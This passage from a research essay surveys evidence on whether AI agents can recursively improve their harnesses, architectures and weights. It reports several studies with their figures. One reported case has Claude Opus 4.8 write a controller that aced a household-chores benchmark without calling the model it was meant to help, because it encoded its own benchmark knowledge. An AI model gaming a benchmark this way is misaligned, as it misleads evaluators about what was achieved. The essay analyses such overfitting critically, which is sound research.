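Such improvements can still carry over. A harness tuned for one programming language and moved unchanged to another helped in 18 of 20 pairings, and on average it kept 63% of the gain from tuning for the new language directly. Rules such as "run the failing test before submitting" are useful almost everywhere. The worst exception was moving a JavaScript harness to TypeScript, where a program can pass its tests and still fail a separate type check that the harness didn't cover. These results come from one run per setting, but like the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer between models, they support premise 4 within programming.

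Other gains have little to do with ability. On a reading benchmark, Jin and colleagues found that an 18-word instruction to give the shortest possible answer raised a model's score by 66.2 points in a minimal harness but only 2.2 in a fuller one. Without the instruction, 96.1% of the model's responses in the minimal harness already contained the right answer, but in the wrong format.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* separates the causes of the gains in 21 settings with a statistically significant improvement. On average, overfitting explains at least 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%, so at most about a third could be an improvement that generalises. For a game of household chores, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a 503-line controller that scored 100% on the search tasks without calling the small model it was supposed to help. The controller also scored almost perfectly on new games, because Opus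 had put its own knowledge of the benchmark into the code.

In any experiment where a strong model designs the harness for a weak one, including Kim and colleagues', the weak model's apparent new abilities may come from the strong model's knowledge. A system that redesigns itself has no stronger model to draw on. The strength of the designing model may matter less when it writes advice instead of whole programs. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven designing models, from Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6. These models mostly edited reusable written instructions, and the average gains they produced differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark.

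If a better harness mainly makes success more frequent, trying more often could serve instead. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares repeated attempts with harness evolution on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with five attempts or rounds allowed. When the models had no tests to check their work, a single attempt in the original harness succeeded 68.2% of the time on average. Letting the model choose the best of five attempts raised this to 72.3%, while harness evolution scored 67.4%. When tests were available, five independent attempts solved 82.0% of tasks at least once, and attempts that built on earlier ones solved 87.1%, compared with 79.0% for five rounds of harness evolution.

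This comparison is a little unfair to harness evolution, because retrying requires extra runs on every new task, whereas a better harness can be reused without another search. The test on new tasks is therefore more important. After a search on 45 tasks and selection on another 10, the average success rate on 34 unused tasks was 63.2%, the same as before the search. A test this small could miss a gain of a few points.

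An experiment at NVIDIA had the opposite pattern, with coverage rising much more than the success rate. Seyoum and Mittur (2026), in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, gave the model Kimi K3 five attempts at each of 12 hardware-debugging tasks. With the original harness, it solved five tasks at least once, and 17 of its 60 attempts were correct. With two evolved harnesses, it solved nine and ten tasks, but only 20 and 21 attempts were correct.

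The new harnesses may have added ability, but only 34 of the original 60 attempts produced an answer that could be scored, compared with 58 and 60 in the new harnesses. Some tasks may have looked impossible only because the agent never finished. The search for new harnesses also used the same 12 tasks. Together, the two new harnesses solved 11 of them, but each failed at least one task that the other solved, so neither agent had all the gains.

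### Whether elicitation could be enough

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* that today's models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. If a model's latent ability is already broad, a harness might produce something close to general intelligence without adding any ability.

This reply is stronger than it may sound, because an agent's reliability on small steps determines what it can do on long projects. If an agent must get all 20 steps of a project right, it has a 12% chance of finishing when it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and an 82% chance when it succeeds 99% of the time. An improvement that only draws out existing ability on each step could therefore look like added ability on the whole project. Many human practices, such as checklists and peer review, are useful for much the same reason.

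But a model's latent ability limits what elicitation can achieve. On LawBench, perfect elicitation would raise GPT-OSS-20B from 19% to about 53%. On a chemistry benchmark in the same study, where the model had to name the ingredients of a reaction, it solved only 28% of problems before tuning and 32% after, even with 64 attempts at each. On SimpleQA, there was almost nothing to elicit until the harness supplied the facts.

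The agent also has to recognise its good attempts. Under the coverage metric, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 answers is right, but a user given all 64 may not know which to trust. Elicitation should therefore work best where answers are easy to test, as with code.

### Tests on frontier models

The models that Kim and colleagues tuned are small by current standards. A frontier model could benefit more from a better harness, because it has more latent ability to draw out and can use complicated tools better. It could also benefit less, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that harness edits usually repair.

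Most of the evidence suggests that a better harness helps stronger models less. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts, the best harness raised Qwen3.8-27B from 0% to 38.5% and GPT-5.6-sol from 60% to 68%. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) reports that repairs to a harness added 18.4 points for GPT-5 mini but 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models have less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the repairs removed about 32% of GPT-5 mini's failures and only 17% of Sonnet's. However, the repairs were based on GPT-5 mini's mistakes, which probably put Sonnet at a disadvantage.

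Very weak models don't benefit much either. On software tasks, Lin and colleagues found gains of 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for the larger Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for Opus 4.6. The weakest models often failed to load the new instructions or stopped following them partway through. A harness tuned for a weak model can also harm a strong one. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol instructions optimised for Qwen3.5-9B, its accuracy on one version of HotpotQA fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. Most of its responses still contained the right answer, but the model was filling the answer field with a worksheet.

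A few studies separate reliability from coverage for frontier models, although they compare existing harnesses, not automatically improved ones. *scBench-Long* (2026) gave models three attempts at each of 21 long biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight tasks at least once in each harness, but it solved six of them in most attempts in one harness and only three in the other, as we would expect if the better harness drew out existing ability. GPT-5.4 does not fit this pattern, since the number of tasks it solved at least once was one in one harness and six in the other.

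*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 on AI research tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's best score in three attempts by at most 0.035 and its average score by at most 0.055. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) likewise concludes that better harnesses mostly improve reliability, not peak performance. But three attempts are far too few to find the limit of a model's ability, and none of these studies repeats Kim and colleagues' test of 64 or 128 attempts on a frontier model.

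The best evidence that a harness can add ability to a strong model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, agents could edit their harness while they played, taking up to 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 on average with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could edit only its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and other parts of the harness. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. The agents wrote programs that compared successive screens or kept track of which positions led where, and some of these programs let them solve games that no other setup solved.

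These edits were made for one game at a time, so they don't show that a finished harness carries over to new games. The ability to build a suitable harness for an unfamiliar task did carry over, and that is arguably closer to general intelligence than any single harness. The games also gave constant feedback, which many real tasks do not. The advantage may not last, because VISTA, the harness that edits only its memory, reportedly got a perfect score on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5. The better model apparently no longer needed the extra tools.

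## Whether improvements help to produce further improvements

The strong version of premise 5 requires recursion, in which some of the changes make the improver itself better. (The improver is the proposer together with the code and instructions that guide its edits.) Iteration, in which the same improver keeps making changes, could satisfy the weak version if the gains last long enough.

### What each predicts for the gains

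Suppose an agent starts at 20% on a test, and each round closes a share r of the gap between its score and 100%. A fixed improver closes the same share every time. With a recursive improver, the share itself grows by a factor of 1 + c per round. If the gap is G, this round's gain is rG and the next round's is r(1 + c) × G(1 − r), so

next gain ÷ this gain = (1 + c)(1 − r)

If the improver is fixed, c is zero and each gain is smaller than the last, whereas a recursive improver's gains grow until r becomes too large, then shrink because the agent has little room left to improve. The table assumes that r starts at 5% and c is 20%.

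| Round | Gain with a fixed improver | Gain with a recursive improver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 8 | 2.8 points | 7.2 points |
| 12 | 2.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 15 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

After five rounds, the agent would score 38% with the fixed improver and 46% with the recursive one. On a 50-task test, chance variation could easily hide that difference. Real gains are also uneven, and a fixed improver can produce a late jump if one repair makes several others possible. Rising scores are therefore weak evidence of recursion, and comparing two improvers on the same starting agent gives much better evidence.

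### An improver that works on itself

Many studies test only iteration. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), for example, every run starts without any memory of earlier runs, and letting the optimiser improve its own instructions is left for future work. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had already made the improver the thing to be improved. Their improver I is a short program that takes a piece of code s, a utility function u that scores code, and a language model L. It asks the model for several better versions of s and returns the one that scores highest. The improver's own score, its "meta-utility", is the average quality of the code it produces over a set of tasks D:

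û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over all (u, s) in D

The improver is itself a piece of code and û is itself a utility function, so the improver can take itself as input:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The model's weights never change. The loop produced gains with GPT-4 but losses with weaker models, so c can be negative when a weak improver writes a worse one, which then writes the next. The loop ran for only a handful of rounds, too few to show whether the gains with GPT-4 would have accelerated.

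### An agent's own score and its descendants

The Self-Taught Optimizer judges an improver by what it produces. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead assumes that an agent with a better benchmark score is also better at editing itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) addresses what Zhou describes as a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. A high-scoring agent can have worse descendants than a lower-scoring one.

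The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to build on using a measure called "clade-level metaproductivity". A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, an idea that Ren and colleagues trace to Huxley. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants solved 45 of 100, while agent B solved 25 of 50 and its descendants solved 65 of 100. A did better than B on its own (60% against 50%), but B's clade did better than A's (60% against 50%). For each clade, the machine randomly draws a plausible success rate from a distribution that narrows as results accumulate. It then builds on the agent whose clade has the higher draw. With a standard choice of distribution, it would pick B about 96% of the time. Under certain assumptions, a system that had the true value of this measure could reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine, but a real system has only estimates.

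Even the clade measure mixes an agent's skill at improving itself with the quality of its code as a starting point. Descendants inherit that code, so they can perform well even if the agent's own edits are mediocre.

### Hyperagents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Hyperagents*. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure for choosing what to improve. This suited programming, because an agent that gets better at fixing code also gets better at editing its own, whereas getting better at writing poetry does not help it do that. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The weights, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

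Over 80 iterations, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark of programming exercises rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. This gain of 18.3 points is close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 16.5, so making the improver editable made little visible difference to programming performance.

The team then tried two other kinds of work. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The search used a walking task, and the final test was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations:

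| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The third row is the important comparison because it differs from the row above only in whether the system can edit its meta agent. But the starting agent scored zero in paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Most runs with a fixed meta agent failed to correct even that in 100 iterations, so a better improver could gain an easy advantage by correcting the format. The advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. These results suggest that a system can learn to do what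 a human designer of improvers does, but not that it can do much more.

The transfer test is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper review and robotics runs and had them improve an agent for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, gave it 50 iterations, and measured how much the best resulting agent improved on the starting one:

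| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median improvement in 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had produced a better improver, not just better starting code. The evolved meta agents had added a log of scores across versions and a memory of what had worked. One memory entry recorded that the most accurate paper reviewer was too harsh and included a plan to combine it with a more balanced version. The result is good evidence that recursion can happen in a harness, although the original improver again left a lot of room for improvement.

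The evidence for continued compounding is much weaker. In runs of 200 iterations, in which the meta agents could keep editing themselves, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original ones 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. The evolved improvers had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations while frozen, so they seem to have sped up early progress without clearly raising the final score. In 200 iterations starting from a human-designed grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. They also compared the improver only before and after the earlier runs, so it is unclear whether it was still getting better when those runs ended.

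### Whether stronger models make better improvers

Recursion could also work through the model, if agents that are better at their tasks write better updates. Lin and colleagues found little sign of this. The gains from the best and worst writers' updates differed by at most 3.1 points, and stronger models did not consistently write better ones. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, a varied set of tasks that agents do using written skills (3.8 points, against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6). Qwen3-235B came first on software tasks but last on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. The benefit from using the updates varied far more, from 1.0 to 19.3 points depending on the benchmark and the model using them.

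If this held generally, an agent could become much better at its tasks without getting better at writing its next update. Then c would be close to zero, and improvements would compound very little. But a difference of 3.1 points is large when the gains are so small. On SkillsBench, Qwen3.5-9B's gain was two and a half times Qwen3-235B's. The updates also consisted mostly of written advice. In one example, an agent had left out a filter when processing data, and Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 both wrote instructions that restored it. Spotting a missing step in the record of a failed attempt may not require a very capable model.

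Differences between models are much larger when they can rewrite the whole harness. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, gave five frontier models a simple harness and a limited budget for testing changes to it. They then scored the final version on hidden tasks by the share of the remaining gap that it closed:

g = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, Claude Opus 5 reached a g of 0.63, equivalent to raising the score from 34% to about 76%. GPT-5.6 Terra reached at most 0.14. Across five successive GPT releases, g rose steadily from 0.03 to 0.49. For five Claude Opus releases, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 but did not rise with every release.

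In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve a harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with gains of 6.2 to 16.6 points on unseen tasks. They chose tasks for their sensitivity to the quality of the harness, so gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. Even so, the two benchmarks suggest that the flat result of Lin and colleagues applies to writing advice, while better models are better at redesigning software.

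However, a loop that changes only the harness can't give itself a better model, so its progress depends on how much the improver's harness matters. Ursekar and colleagues tested this too. Switching the improver's model changed g by 0.142 on average, while switching its harness changed g by only 0.079. The harness that each developer had built for its own model beat a shared open-source one in just 9 of 20 comparisons. A system that edits only its improver's harness is therefore working on the smaller of the two factors, and one where professional engineering brought no consistent advantage. The exception was GAIA, where the improver had to build a working agent from a stub. Both GPT models did considerably better on it in OpenAI's Codex than in any shared harness, so a harness that suits its model can still matter.

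### An agent that works in the harness it edits

The improver itself stayed fixed in both of these benchmarks. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, closed the loop. The starting harness had 49 lines of code and one tool. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. The same model, in the same harness, then read the records and edited the harness that was running it. Xu accepted any version that ran, without checking that it scored better. The average scores on held-out tasks were:

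| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

The two stronger models gained about 5 points, GLM-5.3-Flash's gain could be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna got much worse. In its first round, Luna began deleting old messages to keep conversations short. This removed information the agent needed, so its runs became longer. Luna wrongly attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. As in the Self-Taught Optimizer, a weak model's mistakes led to more mistakes. Testing each version on new tasks before accepting it might have stopped this.

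In one small case, a change to the harness also helped the agent make a further change. GLM-5.3-Flash's fifth update failed because a test script it had written never stopped running. A repair session gave the harness a time limit for commands, and the next attempt at the update succeeded. But Xu didn't compare the loop with a fixed improver, so it is unclear how much such changes helped overall. The held-out tests took place only at the start, after round five and after round seven, which is too few to show whether the gains were speeding up. The limit on new code also fell from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the fifth, so smaller edits later on wouldn't mean the agent had run out of ideas.

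Still, many of the gains were ones an agent can make only once. All four models limited the length of command output in the first round. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. On five benchmarks outside the search, its average score rose by 12.5 points, mostly because shorter output raised one score from 34% to 90%. Scores on the other four benchmarks rose by an average of 1.6 points, which could be chance. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception, since more than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously finished with a wrong answer.

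Rounds six and seven moved to a new benchmark, Claw-Eval. GPT-5.6 Sol gained another 10.4 points on tasks that involved images or video, but its average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7 points. One new rule had made a whole category of tasks in a simulated smartphone assistant impossible. A system can therefore keep improving on new kinds of work, but some of these gains may come with losses on tasks it could already do.

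### How long the gains last

In Evo-Bench, each model had up to 20 rounds. Most found good designs early and then often made changes that lowered the score. Many stopped before the limit because they proposed invalid code or got stuck. This is roughly what one would expect from an improver that does not itself get better, but the limit on rounds also mattered. The two models that Huang and colleagues tested with different budgets both did better with 20 rounds and 48 hours than with 10 rounds and 24 hours.

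GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best harness, which scored 46.3. The starting harness scored 29.7, and a combination of human-designed harnesses scored just above the best one, at 47.5. Most of the gains came from search tasks, where the starting harness had no web tools. No model gained more than 3.3 points on office work. Each result comes from a single run, but Xu's successful loops also ended at about the level of human engineering.

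In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a self-editing improver for 100 rounds to design optimisers, which are programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. One agent edited the optimiser, and a second edited the first agent's instructions and its own. The score was the fraction of the distance to the best possible value that the optimiser covered. It rose from 0.877 to 0.920 in round 4, and one branch of the search later rose from 0.918 to 0.971 in round 63.

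The first jump closed 35% of the remaining gap and the second about 65%, but two jumps, 59 rounds apart, are too few to show that progress was accelerating. Just before the second jump, the improver had changed its own instructions so that it would inspect earlier edits for genuinely new ideas. That may well have helped, but the improver also had 62 rounds of results to learn from, which a fixed improver would have had too.

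A new model could restart progress after a harness has levelled off, although stronger models usually gain less from a good harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), replacing a minimal harness with a full-featured one raised Qwen3-Max's score on software tasks by about 6 points, but the newer Qwen3.7-Max's by only 2.67. The clearest sustained rise in an improver's skill, across the five GPT releases, came from OpenAI training new models, which a loop that leaves the weights unchanged cannot do.

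## Redesigning the network and the weights beneath the harness

In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly improved the harness around Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing the model itself. The gains levelled off after two to four rounds, and Sonnet still did not consistently match Opus 4.7, a stronger model run without the improved harness. The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) calls this limit the "scaffolding ceiling". To get past it, a system has to change its training code, network architecture or weights.

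The main difficulty is slow and expensive feedback. An agent can test a new harness as soon as it has written it, but a new network starts with random weights and can do nothing useful before training. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text, counted in word fragments called tokens. A model with 150 million weights that trains on 15 billion tokens needs about 1.35 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is roughly nine hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. A model with 1.3 billion weights that trains on 100 billion tokens needs about 540 hours, and leading models are far larger.

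Researchers therefore usually test ideas on small models or cut training short. Yu and colleagues, whose agents could also rewrite the neural network inside an optimiser, trained each candidate for 5 passes during the search and only the final one for the full 20. Shortcuts like this can favour designs that learn quickly at first over designs that end up better.

### Code that trains models

Some changes to training code are much easier to test, because a short run shows whether they work. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a pool of programs. As Weng explains, it gives language models some of them with their results, and the models propose edits to marked sections of the code. The system runs the edited programs and keeps the successful ones as starting points for later edits.

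According to the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. The whole training run would speed up by much less. If the kernel took up 5% of the training time, for example, the saving would be about 1%. A faster kernel produces the same model sooner, although a company could use the saved compute for more training.

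In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, in which a coding agent experiments on the code that trains a small language model, nanochat. The agent changes the code, trains the model for a few minutes and checks how well it predicts unseen text. It keeps the change if the result is better and otherwise returns to the previous version. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU).

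Over two days, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026). With so many attempts, some changes would have looked better by luck, so it was important to test them on another model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the changes, found on a version of nanochat with a depth setting of 12, also helped one with a setting of 24. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. However, Fortune calls even the larger model fairly small.

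Some programmers objected that a conventional tuning algorithm would have found most of these changes faster, since many were adjustments to numerical settings. Karpathy replied that a second round had cut the time to 1.65 hours, partly through changes to the architecture. But he had told the agent to look for ideas in another open project, so a person still chose the direction. Autoresearch is also external optimisation, since the agent itself never changed.

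### Network architectures

Automated design of network architectures is older than language models. In neural architecture search, a program proposes a layout, trains it, scores it and uses the score to choose the next one. A ten-layer network with five possible operations for each layer has 5¹⁰ possible layouts, or almost 10 million. Training them all would be impractical, so some methods train one large network that contains every option and score each layout using the relevant part of the shared weights.

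Sharing weights reduces the compute the search needs, but people still have to write the list of options. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) points out that writing the list takes expertise and that people have to rebuild it for each new task. A search over five operations can't add a sixth, so what it can find depends on what its designers thought to include, which is the practical side of premise 2.

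Language models loosen this restriction because they can write the code for a new layer. They are not as good at working out how several design choices interact, since each proposal is close to an independent guess. Conventional search handles these interactions well, but only within a limited set of options. One way to combine the two is to have the language model define the options and a conventional algorithm search them, although weaker models sometimes fail to produce a usable set.

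Two projects from 2025 showed that language models could propose large numbers of architectures. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) trained 1,062 new designs, starting with models of 14 million weights and testing fewer designs at each larger size, up to 350 million. The best beat known architectures on six of nine common benchmarks. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 experiments and reported 105 designs that beat existing ones.

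*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about scale. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so long texts require a lot of computation. Linear attention instead compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The designer must decide what to store in this memory, how to correct it and how to read from it.

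The team consisted of 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra but with written backgrounds in different fields, such as adaptive filtering. Because each experiment was expensive, a scheduler gave the next turn to the agent with the highest score

A = r + c√(log m / n)

Here r is the agent's average reward, n is its number of turns, m is the whole team's number of turns, and c sets how strongly the scheduler favours agents with few turns. Recent turns count for more in r, n and m. An agent earned a reward only if its design beat the best one found so far. The chosen agent wrote a proposal, two reviewers checked it, and another agent wrote the code and trained the model. In 80 rounds, the team trained and evaluated 63 designs with about 150 million weights each.

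The winner adds a second memory to GDN2, an existing design. GDN2 stores associations in a matrix, and what it retrieves depends on the current token. The new memory is a vector that supplies the same general context to every query. When their combined prediction is wrong, the network corrects the vector first and then adjusts the matrix to fit the remaining error. An earlier version corrected the matrix first, which improved text prediction but weakened retrieval. One of the agents reversed the order in response to that result.

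Liu and colleagues then trained the winner and GDN2 with 1.3 billion weights:

| Test | 150 million weights: GDN2 → new design | 1.3 billion weights: GDN2 → new design |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 → 33.84 | 16.05 → 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 → 52.33 | 11.22 → 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 43.60% → 43.29% | 52.65% → 54.53% |
| Retrieval from synthetic texts | 25.79% → 29.76% | 66.86% → 67.29% |
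| Retrieval from real texts | Not tested | 32.52% → 33.41% |

The new design was better on every test at the larger size, so the improvement carried over. But most of the gains it had shown at the smaller size shrank. Its advantage in synthetic retrieval fell from 4.0 points to 0.4, and its advantage in WikiText perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell from 3.1% to 1.9%. In common-sense reasoning, a small loss became a gain of 1.9 points. On real texts, the new design beat GDN, an older architecture, by only 0.24 points.

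The simplified test that guided the search also greatly overstated the retrieval gain. On that test, the winning design scored 50.0% and GDN2 scored 28.9%, a lead of 21 points. On the full test, with the same small models, the lead was 4 points. The design evidently did well partly because it suited the simplified test.

People still set the boundaries and the goal of this search. They fixed the number of layers and the rest of the network around the memory, and they rejected any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with text prediction as the only goal, the winning design had a much lower LAMBADA perplexity (46.40) but did worse on the other three tests.

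Other evidence about transfer is mixed. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run about 100 experiments on an image-recognition network. The design was strong on small benchmarks but fell short of the best networks on ImageNet-1K, a much larger one. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) reports that all 41 of its agent's discoveries transferred between molecular data and ordinary language, but this is transfer between kinds of data, not between model sizes.

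Testing at larger sizes takes a lot of compute. By the rule of thumb above, training one model with 1.3 billion weights, about a hundredth of the size of GPT-OSS-120B, takes nearly as much compute as training all 63 of Liu and colleagues' small models. GPT-6 Astra also didn't improve from the design it had helped to find, because its own network stayed the same. For it to benefit, a company would have to build the new design into the model that runs the agents, which could mean training that model again from the beginning.

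### Weights

Changing the weights of an existing model takes less compute than training a new network, and the model can write its own training material. STaR, a 2022 method that *SIA* lists among earlier self-improvement loops, trains a model on its own reasoning. The model answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning. A program checks the answers, discards the reasoning that led to wrong ones, and trains the model on the rest. The new version then tries the questions again.

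Suppose a question asks for the price of 12 pens when three cost £2. An attempt that divides the pens into four groups and answers £8 becomes training material, while one that multiplies 12 by 2 does not. Only the answer is checked, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach £8 is also kept. The model would learn nothing from a question it never answers correctly. STaR partly avoids this by giving the model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. Much of the benefit is still likely to come from eliciting abilities the model already has.

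Later methods also let a model propose new training examples and directions for the update, but the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that researchers still set the objective, the tests and the rule for updating the weights. STaR is therefore a borderline case of self-modification.

SIA, from May 2026, gives more of these decisions to an agent. It works on one task at a time, with three parts:

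1. A Meta-Agent writes the first harness for a task.
2. A task agent, running on GPT-OSS-120B, attempts the task in that harness.
3. A Feedback-Agent reads the full record and decides whether to rewrite the harness or train the weights. If it chooses training, it also chooses the algorithm.

The task agent then tries again, and the loop continues until the budget runs out. In all three experiments, the Feedback-Agent started with the harness and switched to the weights when progress stalled.

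SIA trains the model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which can be removed to restore the original model. If a layer contains a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix W, ordinary training can change all 16 million numbers in it. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,000 × 32 and A is 32 × 4,000, and trains only the 256,000 numbers in B and A.

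The training algorithm depended on the task. When SIA wrote kernels for a biology program, most attempts failed or were very slow, so the Feedback-Agent chose a method that weights each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. If β is 0.2, an attempt with a reward of 1.0 counts 90 times as much as one with a reward of 0.1, which lets the model learn from rare successes.

| Task | First harness | Best harness, original weights | Harness and weights |
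|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese legal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speed score for the kernel | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from genetic data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training the weights helped every time, but these results probably overstate how much. In the legal task, SIA trained the model on rewards from the same test cases that supplied the final score, so the score of 70.1% is not a fair estimate for new cases. In the kernel task, weight training cut the running time by 92% compared with the best program from harness changes alone, but that program was more than ten times slower than one researchers already had. *SIA-W*, a conference abstract on the project, gives a reduction of only 19%, and a gain of 16 points instead of 20 on the legal task.

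The gain in the genetic task came from two extra lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. SIA treats this as biological knowledge that had entered the weights. But a harness could contain the same two lines, so the experiment shows only that the search over harnesses didn't find them.

Weng also points out that the Meta-Agent and the Feedback-Agent both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than GPT-OSS-120B. The training rewards came from a grader, so the weaker model was not simply copying Sonnet's answers. But Sonnet wrote the harness, chose the training methods and decided when to switch between them, so we don't know whether GPT-OSS-120B could have improved itself this way. SIA did not test weight training without the harness changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

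### Harness runs as training data

Recursive Harness Self-Improvement (July 2026) connects the layers differently. It builds on the idea that developers could train a later model on the records, or "traces", that an agent leaves while working in a better harness.

The harness in this method is a written plan that sets out the roles and instructions of a team of agents, the information they pass to one another, and the order of their work. The team carries out a task, and a language model compares the result with the one from the previous round. Another model then revises the plan using the history of these comparisons. Each round needs only one new run and one comparison, whereas comparing every pair of ten harnesses would need ten runs and 45 comparisons.

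Lee and colleagues tested the method on 30 machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After two rounds, Sonnet 4.6 on its "high" reasoning setting won 20 of 30 comparisons with the same model on its maximum setting. Opus 4.8 with the plan also beat a built-in mode that coordinates several agents and cost about 60% less, but it cost 69% more than Opus 4.8 on the high setting without the plan.

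The saving appears to cover only the final run. Each plan is specific to one task, so a user would also have to pay for the earlier attempts at that task. Language models judged the results by the same criteria that guided the revisions, so some of the improvement may be in presentation that the judges like. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the traces, so they have not shown that better traces lead to a better model.

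Fan and Huang (2026) explain in *HELIX* why traces from several harnesses could be particularly useful for training. If the same model attempts the same repair in two harnesses, both attempts might fix the bug while one breaks another feature. Training on the pair could teach the model to prefer the repair that doesn't. In their experiment, the best of 65 harnesses solved 4% more tasks than the standard one, whereas all 65 together solved up to 58% more, partly because they made many more attempts. Fan and Huang turned some of the runs into 438 training records but left the training for later.

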